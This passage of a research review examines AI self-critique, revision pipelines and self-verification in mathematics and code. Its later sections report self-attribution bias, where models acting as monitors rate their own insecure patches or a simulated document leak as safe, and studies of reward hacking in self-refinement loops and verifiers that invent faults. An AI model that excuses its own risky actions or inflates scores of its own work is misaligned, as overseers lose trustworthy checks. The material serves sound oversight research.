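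Filtering without rewriting reduced misbehaviour less in another of their experiments. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI had resisted temptation and trained Claude on those. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent, though the two results are not directly comparable because the transcripts covered different situations from the advice conversations. *GR-SAP* (2026) compared the two methods more directly. When a safety model flagged harmful responses in the training data, revising them produced a safer model than discarding them. The paper's explanation is that the flagged responses came from the hardest requests, which a model most needs to learn from.

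*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on a model from the chip company Nvidia, describes a different combination of steps. Nvidia chose a policy for each safety prompt in advance, generated a response under that policy, and then discarded, rather than repaired, any response that a classifier flagged as unsafe.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter followed by a rewrite. A model receives the company's safety policy and writes several answers with its reasoning, and an AI judge discards those that help with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. Another model then rewrites the reasoning in the remaining examples to read like general thinking about safety rather than recite the policy. This may well be good training material, but the written reasons are no longer the ones the first model gave.

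The filter is also a weaker check when it is prone to the same errors as the reviser. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a single model, Claude Opus 5, generated the training texts, rewrote them and scored them. If it had misread the constitution while rewriting, it could easily have made the same mistake while scoring.

Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, moved critique and revision from the data pipeline to the finished model. They trained five models to draft an answer, criticize it against principles supplied with the request, and revise it if necessary. In comparisons on principles that had not appeared in the new method's training, an AI judge preferred the final answers to those of a model trained with their version of Constitutional AI about 77 percent of the time.

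Rewarding a model for improving its own draft gives it an incentive to write a bad draft. Bell and colleagues therefore also penalized the model when its draft was worse than the untrained model's answer.

They present the written critiques as a record that users can audit, but acknowledge that their results cannot rule out final answers that are unfaithful to the reasoning. The defence that revisions are only training data does not apply here, because the revised answer goes straight to the user.

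## Models that correct their own reasoning and proofs

Many mathematics problems have a single right answer, so researchers can count how often a model's revisions fix its work and how often they damage it. Judging whether a rewritten chatbot answer is better takes people or a model that imitates their judgments. Researchers have disputed the mathematics results since 2023. Early papers reported that models improve their own answers, and critics replied that the improvement disappears when nobody tells the model which answers are wrong. More recently, systems that write, check and rewrite proofs have reached gold-medal scores on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

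### Self-Refine and the reply to it

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it, repeating the last two steps without extra training. Across seven tasks, which included dialogue, code and constrained writing, the final versions scored about 20 percentage points higher on average than the first attempts. Mathematics was an exception. GPT-4's score on grade-school word problems rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. ChatGPT found nothing wrong with 94 percent of its own solutions, so it had little to revise.

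*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared revision with and without an answer key. The researchers used the key to stop revision as soon as the model's answer was right. Without the key, the model reviewed every answer and decided what to change.

| Model and test | First answer right (%) | After revision with the key (%) | After one round without it (%) |
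|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 |

With the answer key, the model retries only its wrong answers, so it never revises a right one. In the formula from the start of this report, the false-rejection rate becomes zero, so accuracy can only rise. On a multiple-choice test, it would rise even if the model picked at random from the remaining options. A user with a new question has no answer key, so only the last column resembles ordinary use.

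### When self-correction worked

Kamoi and colleagues looked for the conditions that explain the conflicting results. They found no reliable evidence that models improve their answers to general tasks when the only feedback comes from prompting the models themselves. Several studies that reported improvement had used the correct answers to produce it. Reflexion, for example, generated feedback by comparing the model's answer with the correct one.

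Other studies had started from needlessly poor answers. Some of Self-Refine's initial prompts contained misleading examples, while its revision prompts described the task properly, so the second attempt could improve simply because the model now had the right instructions. Huang and colleagues demonstrated this on a task that requires writing a sentence with a given list of words. Self-Refine had reported that revision raised the score from 44 to 67 percent. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement clearly in the first prompt, first attempts scored 81.8 percent, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

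The survey makes the same objection to Constitutional AI, because nobody had told the model to be harmless when it wrote its first answers. The safer revisions therefore don't show that the model could improve on its best effort.

Self-correction did work when the feedback came from a reliable outside source, such as a program that runs the code or a search engine that finds relevant documents. It also worked on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For instance, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately. Training models specifically to criticize and revise helped too, though most of the successful studies used more than 100,000 examples. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that producing feedback is the main weakness, since models can use reliable feedback when they get it.

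*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. It tested several correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets and averaged the results over several models. Self-Refine raised scores on a set of competition mathematics problems from 75.1 to 81.8 percent. Its largest gain, from 18.6 to 40.7 percent, came on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science with four options per question. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so the first answers were worse than guesses, which suggests that poor prompts or wrongly formatted answers explain part of the gain. DeepSeek-V3, which had already been trained to check its reasoning, showed little change in its scores on most of the tests.

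### Noticing an error without fixing it

A model can correctly reject an answer and then replace it with another wrong one. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) measured how often replacements are wrong. They tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on mathematics and science questions. In some runs a model reviewed its own answer, and in others three copies of a model read each other's answers and revised. When a model changed an answer, the new one was wrong 53 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the model, test and method. For models reviewing their own answers, the range was 65 to 89 percent.

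The researchers counted every changed answer as a detected error, so their count includes random variation and changes to answers that had been right. The paper puts changes to right answers at under 2 percent of all changes, but its scores imply many more. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to the hardest GPQA questions, it changed 21.65 percent of them, and about 34 percent of the new answers were right, or about 7 per 100 questions. If nearly all the changed answers had been wrong before, the score should have risen by about 7 points, but it fell by 2. For that to happen, about 9 answers per 100 must have gone from right to wrong, which is more than 40 percent of the changes. Answers that the marking program could not read may explain part of the discrepancy, but the paper puts those below 6 percent.

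A wrong replacement also doesn't lower the score if the old answer was already wrong. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, 84 percent of GPT-4.1's new answers in the group runs were wrong, yet its score rose from 36.7 to 45.2 percent. The researchers think that voting among the three copies produced much of this gain. Accuracy rises whenever a model repairs more answers than it damages, so the researchers are wrong to argue that extra rounds cannot raise expected accuracy while most replacements are wrong. For example, a model that replaces ten wrong answers with nine other wrong answers and one right one gains a point.

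Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, more cleanly separated noticing an error from fixing it by telling each model whether its answer was right, without revealing the correct one. Each question on the mathematics test had four options, so a model that drops its wrong answer and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time, a recovery rate of 0.333.

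| Model | Wrong answers corrected after being told |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.168 |
| Mistral Large | 0.171 |
| *Random guess among the other three options* | *0.333* |
| GPT-4o | 0.334 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.372 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.413 |

Two models did half as well as random guessing. A model can score below chance if it keeps its original answer or moves to the next most tempting wrong option. The information still raised every model's overall score, partly because the models kept at least 97 percent of the answers they were told were right.

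Without this help, the models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect their errors, but their scores barely changed. Perfectly reliable feedback was not enough for the weaker models, at least, to find the right answer, which complicates the survey's conclusion that feedback is the main weakness. But the feedback only marked an answer as wrong, and a critique that explained the fault might have helped more.

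Tao and colleagues also gave the tasks to people without specialist training. On the same mathematics test, these workers' average accuracy rose from 83 to 88 percent on the second attempt. Tao and colleagues argue that the models failed because a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about the right answer without outside information. The human results count against this as a general rule, because nobody told the workers which answers were wrong either, and rechecking a sum can reveal a mistake without adding new information.

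The instructions probably contributed to the models' poor results. The second prompt asked them to agree or disagree with the earlier answer, which may have encouraged changes. On a separate task, predicting the ratings of film reviews, all five models became less accurate when they revised their answers. A prompt that asked for changes only when the model found a specific error made the decline smaller but did not eliminate it. Four of the five models date from 2024, though the paper reports the same general pattern for the newer GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2.

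*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) proposes an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which stronger models correct a smaller share of their errors because the errors they still make are deeper. DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of three models on 500 grade-school problems, corrected 5 of its 30 errors (17 percent). GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected 45 of 168 (27 percent) and Claude 3 Haiku 43 of 148 (29 percent). With only 30 errors from the strongest model, the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. The models are also old, with GPT-3.5 Turbo dating from 2023 and Claude 3 Haiku from early 2024.

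Li also found that Claude 3 Haiku identified only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong when asked whether they contained an error, but fixed 43 when asked to check and correct them. A critic built on this model and allowed only to comment would have reported about a third as many errors as the model could fix. Li gave the models only wrong solutions to correct, so the experiment does not show how many correct solutions the same request would have damaged.

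### DeepSeekMath-V2: rewarding honest self-assessment

A critic can check more in a proof than in a short answer, because a proof shows every step. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs, find their faults and fix them.

The researchers began with a verifier, a critic that lists the faults in a proof and gives it a score. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a proof with minor errors 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof 0. They then trained the verifier with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the mathematicians' scores.

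The verifier could still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while describing a fault that did not exist. Mathematicians therefore also marked the verifier's reports, and the researchers used these marks to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so that invented faults reduced the reward. The meta-verifier's average quality score for the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's own scores remained as accurate as before.

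The next step was to train the author, which the paper calls the generator. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, an early version tended to call its work correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. (The next section looks at this kind of leniency.) The researchers therefore made the generator end each proof with a self-assessment in the verifier's format, and rewarded both parts:

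**Reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-score × quality of the self-assessment**

The verifier supplies the proof score. The accuracy of the self-score is 1 minus the difference between the generator's score and the verifier's. The meta-verifier judges the quality of the written assessment. The table shows the highest reward available in five cases.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Highest possible reward |
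|---|---|---|
| 1 (complete) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 (fundamentally flawed) | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 (fundamentally flawed) | 1 | 0 |

The generator always gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and a higher one still for repairing it. The larger weight on the proof also matters, because if most of the reward were for honesty, the generator could do well by writing bad proofs and describing their faults accurately.

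As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to mark. The researchers had the verifier examine each proof many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm the faults the verifier reported. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human marking entirely.

The finished model both writes and checks proofs. For the hardest problems, it starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 assessments of each. It selects the 64 proofs with the best average scores and chooses eight assessments of each, preferably ones that found faults. It then writes a revised proof from each combination of proof and assessment. The cycle repeats up to 16 times, or until a proof passes all 64 assessments.

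Mathematicians marked the model's proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also solved four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human participant scored 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof.

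These results show that a model can successfully revise its own reasoning without an answer key, but not how much the revisions contributed, because the system also wrote many proofs and chose the best. In a smaller experiment on 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO, average scores rose substantially as the model revised its proofs up to seven times. But the scores came from DeepSeek's own verifier, and DeepSeek had trained the generator to get high scores from that kind of verifier.

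### Aletheia: separate parts for writing, checking and rewriting

Google DeepMind's Aletheia has a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all running on the same Gemini model (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, 2026). In a diagram of the system in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026), the reviser repairs any solution in which the verifier finds minor faults and returns it for another check. If the verifier finds a critical flaw, the generator starts again. Aletheia stops when the verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out, and it can report that it found no solution.

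The reviser can therefore change a proof but cannot approve it. This is the permission level at which another part of the system approves changes, although here the same underlying model both revises and approves.

The designers separated the verifier because they found that, with suitable instructions and without its earlier reasoning in view, the model could recognize flaws it had missed while writing. They suggest that it may miss these flaws at first because training rewards guessing or bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look well supported.

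Aletheia scored 93 percent on 30 olympiad-level problems. Deep Think, Google's system for difficult reasoning, scored lower with the same base model at every amount of computation the researchers tried. On PhD-level exercises, Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60 percent of the problems, and more than 82 percent of those solutions were correct. Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer answers in exchange for more reliable ones, since checking answers takes time.

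The verifier was much less reliable on open research problems. In December 2025, the team gave Aletheia 700 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. It returned 212 solutions as potentially correct. Mathematicians could reach a clear verdict on 200 of them and found 137 (68.5 percent) fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a reading of the question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Only 13 correctly answered the intended question, and some of those solutions were already in the literature.

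Some of this failure comes from how hard the problems are. When very few attempts are right, even a verifier that stops most bad proofs will approve more bad ones than good ones. Aletheia did hold back 488 of its 700 attempts. The misread questions are a different kind of error, because a proof can be valid at every step and still prove the wrong thing. A reviser that only repairs gaps in the argument will not fix that.

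Later versions of Aletheia did better. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions on FirstProof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had not yet published. Both versions submitted solutions to the same six problems and none to the other four. Most of the experts consulted judged nine of the twelve solutions correct, including at least one for each of the six problems, though they disagreed about one of the nine.

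The last automatic check of the solutions used a critic with unusually broad permissions. It had to label each solution correct, wrong or fixable. For a wrong solution, it had to explain the flaw without writing a new solution. For a fixable one, it had to write out a complete corrected proof, not just list the fixes. The paper describes no further automatic check of these rewritten proofs.

The critic blocked one solution and rewrote two. The experts accepted one of the rewritten proofs and found a critical flaw in the other, a polished rewrite of an approach the critic had judged basically sound. That proof used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the structure of a shape, without showing that a condition the rule requires was met. Two rewrites are too few to estimate how often the critic's rewrites contain such errors.

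### Newer systems and stricter checks

*QED* (2026) describes an open-source system for research mathematics. Its designers separated the prover from the verifier because shared context had produced circular reasoning. They tested it on problems from 18 research projects. In one configuration, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and mathematicians later accepted all 17.

This is a far better record than Aletheia's on the Erdős problems, but the systems used different models and faced different questions. With no errors in 17 cases, the true rate of false acceptance could still be as high as about 16 percent. Some of the 197 rejected proofs may also have been sound, and the figures don't measure how many.

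Long proofs remain especially difficult. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) identifies subtle logical gaps as a critical weakness of systems that evaluate their own long arguments in ordinary language. It proposes breaking a proof into structured steps and checking each one separately. As with the list of politicians, checking one item at a time is easier than judging the whole.

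### Why these systems succeed where a simple prompt failed

DeepSeek's verifier learned from mathematicians' marks, which fits the survey's finding that training can make self-correction work. But training a special verifier isn't essential. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) cites a pipeline that Huang and Yang built by hand around existing models. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, it solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems, far more than those models solved without it. These models were also much stronger than those in the 2023 experiments, so better base models probably explain some of the improvement since then.

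The rules for accepting a revision also differ. In the simple prompting experiments, the last version counted as the answer, even if the model had just replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Aletheia's verifier checks each revised proof, so a bad revision replaces a sound proof only if the verifier wrongly rejects the sound proof, the reviser damages it, and the verifier then approves the damaged version.

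In the invented case from the start of this report, revision damaged 6 right answers. If the second check caught errors at the critic's usual rate of 75 percent, only one or two of those 6 would get through. The others would go back for another attempt or end with no answer. The second check would help less if the critic tended to miss the same errors that the reviser made, which is a real risk when one model does both jobs.

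Computation is another possible explanation. DeepSeek's search writes 4,096 assessments per problem before it revises anything, and a system that makes many attempts can succeed by choosing well among them, as Saunders and colleagues found with summaries. Feng and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing Aletheia with Deep Think at similar amounts of computation. Aletheia still did better, but it differed from Deep Think in several ways, including its separate verifier, revisions and fresh starts. To measure what revision adds, researchers would need to keep the verifier and the amount of computation the same and replace every revision with a new attempt.

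## Models that go easy on their own work

DeepSeek and the designers of Aletheia found that a model can miss faults in what it has just written. A critic that revises work is in the same position when it checks its revision. The clearest evidence on how this affects judgement comes from an experiment in which models rated their own code and actions but did not revise them.

### One patch, three places in the conversation

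Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate work that appeared in one of three places:

- In a fresh context, the work arrives in the user's message, and nothing in the conversation suggests that the model produced it.
- In the previous-turn format, the work is in the model's own last message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces the work and rates it in a single response.

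A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates the work more favourably in the second or third format than in the first. The work is the same in all three, so its quality and style cannot explain the difference.

The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one experiment, the models wrote patches, which are code changes meant to fix a reported problem, and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The problems came from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests that show whether a patch works. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that many of the patches would be wrong.

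They used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. A perfect critic scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Where the model sees its patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
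| Fresh context | 0.99 | 1 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 8 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 |

The separation got worse because ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones. These figures describe a single model, but the paper is inconsistent about which one. The text names Claude Sonnet 4, while a graph's caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code.

In another test, the researchers planted comments in the code that steered models towards insecure patches, and kept only the cases in which a model had followed them. They then asked the model whether to approve the patch. In one setting, the model was about five times as likely to approve the patch when it appeared as the model's own work.

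In a few cases, Claude Opus 4 rated a leak of confidential documents in a simulated office 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Across the computer-use tests, reversals in the opposite direction, with the higher risk rating going to the model's own action, were five to ten times rarer.

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before it rated risky code weakened its bias toward its own work in some cases, but not consistently. Khullar and colleagues suggest that long reasoning can help because it makes the conversation look less like the one in which the model would have produced the work.

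The tests used short, simple conversations, so they don't show how large the bias is in an agent that has worked on a program for hours. The study also included no models newer than August 2025.

### Telling the model that it wrote the work

Telling a model that the work is its own does not seem to be enough to make it lenient. Khullar and colleagues kept an insecure patch in a fresh context and changed only the stated author. Whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody, a given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a 10-point scale. The ratings shifted a lot only when the patch was in the model's own part of the conversation.

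Later work suggests that labels do matter somewhat. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten newer models rate sets of story ingredients, such as events and characters. Models had picked the ingredients from a common list instead of writing them, so the sets carried no trace of anyone's writing style. Labeling a set "your own selection" instead of another model's raised its average scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a 7-point scale, depending on the quality being rated. The set's true source made no difference.

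The two results are closer than they look, because a half-point spread on a 10-point scale allows for an effect almost as large as the one Chae and colleagues found. Their task was also a matter of taste, so a label could influence the score more easily than it could in judging a security flaw.

A label can also remove models' tendency to stick with their own earlier answers when they can see them. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), this bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. The model then changed its mind about as often with the answer visible (33.2 percent) as with it hidden (31.3 percent).

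Newer models seem less sensitive to this kind of framing. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether models would commit to a moral position that the prompt presented as their own earlier judgement. GPT-4o did so 90 percent of the time, but only 29 percent when the same position was presented as a third party's suggestion. The gap was similar in two other older models and much smaller in five newer ones. Anthropic tested whether its models favour transcripts they are told Claude wrote. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model and Opus 4.6 favoured such transcripts by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable preference. These tests used stated authorship, the weaker trigger in Khullar's experiment, so they do not show that newer models are also less sensitive to the stronger one.

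### Why tests on other authors' work miss the bias

Developers usually test a critic on a fixed collection of examples, so that people have to label them only once. Other models or people wrote most of those examples. Khullar and colleagues found that self-attribution bias often disappears in such tests, even when the researchers insert the work into the critic's own turn. On patches by another author, AUROC was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and the same-turn format. A developer who saw those figures would conclude that a model can rate work it has just done as well as it could in a fresh context. Staying in the same context also saves computation, because the system can reuse what it has already computed for the conversation.

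If the graph's caption is right, this comparison used two different critics, with Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code in one case and GPT-5 rating its own in the other. But the claim has other support, because the researchers also had models rate one another's patches and found that ratings were inflated mostly when a model rated its own.

The bias can also appear when models rate work they did not produce. Ratings shifted in 200 computer-use scenarios that came from elsewhere. On essays about ethical dilemmas by other authors, three models became more lenient on average and seven became harsher when an essay was presented as their own.

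The bias is usually strongest when the model produced the work and the work appears in its own turn. Putting work in the model's turn can sometimes be enough to cause the bias even if the model didn't write it, as in the computer-use scenarios, but authorship alone seems to have little effect. In replies to questions about the post *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, the research team reported that models showed minimal leniency towards their own patches in a fresh context.

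### Errors that models correct only in someone else's text

An earlier experiment showed that a model can treat the same mistake differently depending on whose turn it appears in. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted errors, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, into either the user's message or the model's own unfinished answer, then let the model continue and checked whether it reached the right result.

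Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

**Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's turn ÷ accuracy when it is in the user's turn)**

For example, a model that corrects 80 of 100 errors in the user's message, but only 28 of the same errors in its own, has a blind spot of 65 percent. Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5 percent across 14 openly available models. The models could evidently recognize many of these errors, since they corrected them when they appeared in the user's message.

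Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Ordinary training examples show polished answers and almost never contain a phrase like "hold on" followed by a correction. Training one small model on 5,306 examples that did include corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 percent without any training.

Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot. Khullar and colleagues found that more reasoning did not reliably help, but they measured how a model rates finished work, while Tsui measured whether it recovers from an error while still working on a problem. A model could be good at recovering from errors and still rate finished work generously.

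Tests that use inserted errors also exaggerate how much it helps to present a model's text as the user's. When Tsui did this with real errors that models had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. They may not have known enough to catch the rest wherever the text appeared.

Researchers can only partly explain why the position matters. In two small models, Tsui found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes the model's turn from the user's, and the models corrected more of their own errors when Tsui weakened this pattern. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) describes a related effect, in which a yes or no answer in a model's earlier turn shifted its answer to a different question, although the conversation contained no instruction to be consistent.

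### Scores that rise during revision

None of these models revised finished work over several rounds. Two studies from 2024 tracked how a model's scores change when it does.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 human-written college application essays. One copy of a model, the judge, scored each essay and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. After five rounds, the researchers compared the judge's scores with those of human readers, each of whom saw only one version of any essay.

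With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human readers', and in the last round the readers' ratings fell. When the same model scored each version without seeing the conversation, its scores stayed close to the readers'. So GPT-3.5 could score the essays reasonably well, but stopped doing so inside the revision loop.

The gap between the judge's scores and the readers' ratings was clear when both copies saw the same number of earlier drafts, even just one, but it was not statistically significant when one copy saw more than the other. Pan and colleagues think a shared history leads both copies to misread the scoring guide in the same way. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the gap was smaller and the readers' ratings were rising again by the end.

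In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) followed six models through ten rounds of revision on translation and other tasks. To check the main result, a graduate student marked three of the models' translations from Yoruba into English on a 25-point scale. The translations did not measurably improve with revision, but the models overrated them by more. GPT-4 overrated its first translations by 8.1 points and its final ones by 14.6, Gemini by 9.6 and 17.6, and GPT-3.5 by 19.6 and 21.9.

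Shared history does not explain this result as easily, because each model saw only the latest version. The rule for accepting revisions probably contributed. A model kept a revision only if it scored it higher than the old version. Any judge makes errors, and keeping whatever it scores highest tends to keep work that it overrates, even if it does not favour its own writing. In a separate test without revision, Xu and colleagues had LLaMA2-7B write several translations and pick the best. It overrated its translation by 8.75 points when it wrote only one, and its pick by 20.9 points when it chose from 32.

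The models did improve their translations when the feedback came from an outside program with access to a correct translation. The program only marked the errors, so the models still had to work out the corrections.

Inflated scores don't always mean worse work. *PaperAnchor* (2026) studied AI systems that write research papers. A reviewer's scores for one writing model rose by about 6 points during revision, but fresh reviews of the first and last drafts showed no reliable gain once the researchers removed the effect of picking the best of three versions. The researchers had expected the share of wrong numbers in the papers to rise, but it did not consistently do so.

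### How much a fresh context helps

Khullar's and Pan's results both suggest moving the final judgement to a new conversation. The benefit is less certain when the critic lists faults instead of giving a score.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, and had the same model review them. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of real errors a review finds with the share of its reported errors that are real.

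| Review by the same model | Planted errors found (%) | Reported errors that were real (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review in a fresh context | 27.1 | 31.5 | 28.6 |
| One review in the original conversation | 28.3 | 26.2 | 27.1 |
| A second review in the original conversation | 22.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

The fresh review was significantly better than the second review in the original conversation, but not significantly better than the first. The paper's first version claimed an advantage over both. Song withdrew part of that claim after finding that the advantage came from the first of three runs and that the records of another run were unreliable. The remaining records contain no raw output from the model, so the evidence is weak both for and against an advantage.

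The review in the original conversation found about as many real errors and reported more false ones. If leniency were the main problem, it should have found fewer real errors. Same-model critics can also be too harsh. In Tanveer's experiment, one rejected 35 percent of the right answers. Perhaps asking for a list of faults leaves less room for leniency than asking for a score, but no experiment here compares the two directly.

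### What a fresh context leaves in place

Two other problems look like self-attribution bias but have different causes, and a new conversation does not remove them.

| Problem | Why faulty work passes | Does a fresh context help? | Does a different model help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attribution bias | The conversation presents the work as the critic's own | Yes | Yes |
| Self-preference | The critic favours the kind of text it would write | No | Yes, unless the two models write alike |
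| Shared blind spot | The critic would make the same mistake | No | Only if the other model would not make it |

Self-preference is the tendency of an AI judge to favour its own answers over others'. Much of the evidence for it has another explanation. A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may find the question too hard to judge. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often preferred that one too. On average, uncertainty on hard questions accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference they measured when repeating four earlier studies.

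One Gemma model, however, still favoured its own inferior answers by about 23 percentage points more than comparable answers from other models. Chae and colleagues found no overall self-preference when their judges did not know who had chosen the story ingredients, but that test had removed writing style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every AI judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than the other judges ranked them, though the size of the effect depended heavily on how the researchers measured it.

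A model can miss errors in its own work without favouring it. If two copies of a model both believe a false statement, the second will approve it no matter who wrote it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overestimate the accuracy of weaker models because they mark a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it themselves. The overestimate was often larger for models from the judge's own developer. Using a different developer's model as the critic may also protect less over time, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable.

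For now, a second model finds some errors that the first misses. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* with the same 30 documents and programs. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent of the planted errors between them, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A smaller, cheaper model from another developer was no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

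### After the critic has rewritten the work

The case against letting critics revise rests on an inference from these results. Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when the text being rated was in the model's own turn and the model had really written it. Both conditions hold once a critic has rewritten a program. If the critic then rates the new version in the same conversation, it may approve faults that it would catch in a new conversation.

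The inference is plausible, but no published experiment seems to measure how accurately a critic tells sound work from faulty work before and after revising it. Khullar's models had written the whole patch, whereas a critic that replaces two lines in a long program has written only those lines. It might go easy on just the new lines, on the whole program, or on neither.

In the nearest test, a small one, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini score 100 translations from an outside system, paraphrase them and score the paraphrases. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated the outside translations. All three models scored their own paraphrases higher relative to actual quality than they had scored the originals, mainly because the paraphrases were worse and the models mistook them for improvements.

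This shows that a model can score a text too highly once it has put the text into its own words. It does not show that the model became worse at finding faults. The wording changed along with the authorship, so the cause could be a preference for its own style. The models were also rewriting for style, while a critic normally rewrites to fix a fault.

In a direct test, the critic would judge each revision twice, once in the conversation where it wrote the revision and once in a fresh context, and researchers would count how many known faults it missed each time. The test should also include a critic that only comments, because a critic may go easy on changes it asked for even if it did not write them. Pan's judge never edited an essay, yet its scores drifted away from the readers' scores as the other copy followed its advice.

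## Measuring diagnosis and repair separately

When a review improves a piece of work, the final score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from finding the faults and how much from fixing them. Two experiments from 2026 separate finding from fixing by keeping the reviser the same and changing the critic. In one, a model revises its answers to mathematics problems after reviews by critics of different quality. In the other, an image editor follows instructions from an ordinary critic, a trained critic, and a program that has access to the list of faults the test will penalize. Faults that remain after the editor follows the program's instructions show the editor's limits.

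### One author, three critics

The counts at the start of this report come from Tanveer's mathematics experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the solutions and also reviewed them. The critic from a different developer was OpenAI's mid-tier gpt-oss-20b. A third critic, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, could solve almost none of the problems. None of the critics saw the right answers, and a program checked the final numerical answers, so no AI judge affected the score.

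Putting those counts into the formula shows how the score rose from 52 to 58 after self-review (not a significant gain) and to 64 after review by OpenAI's model:

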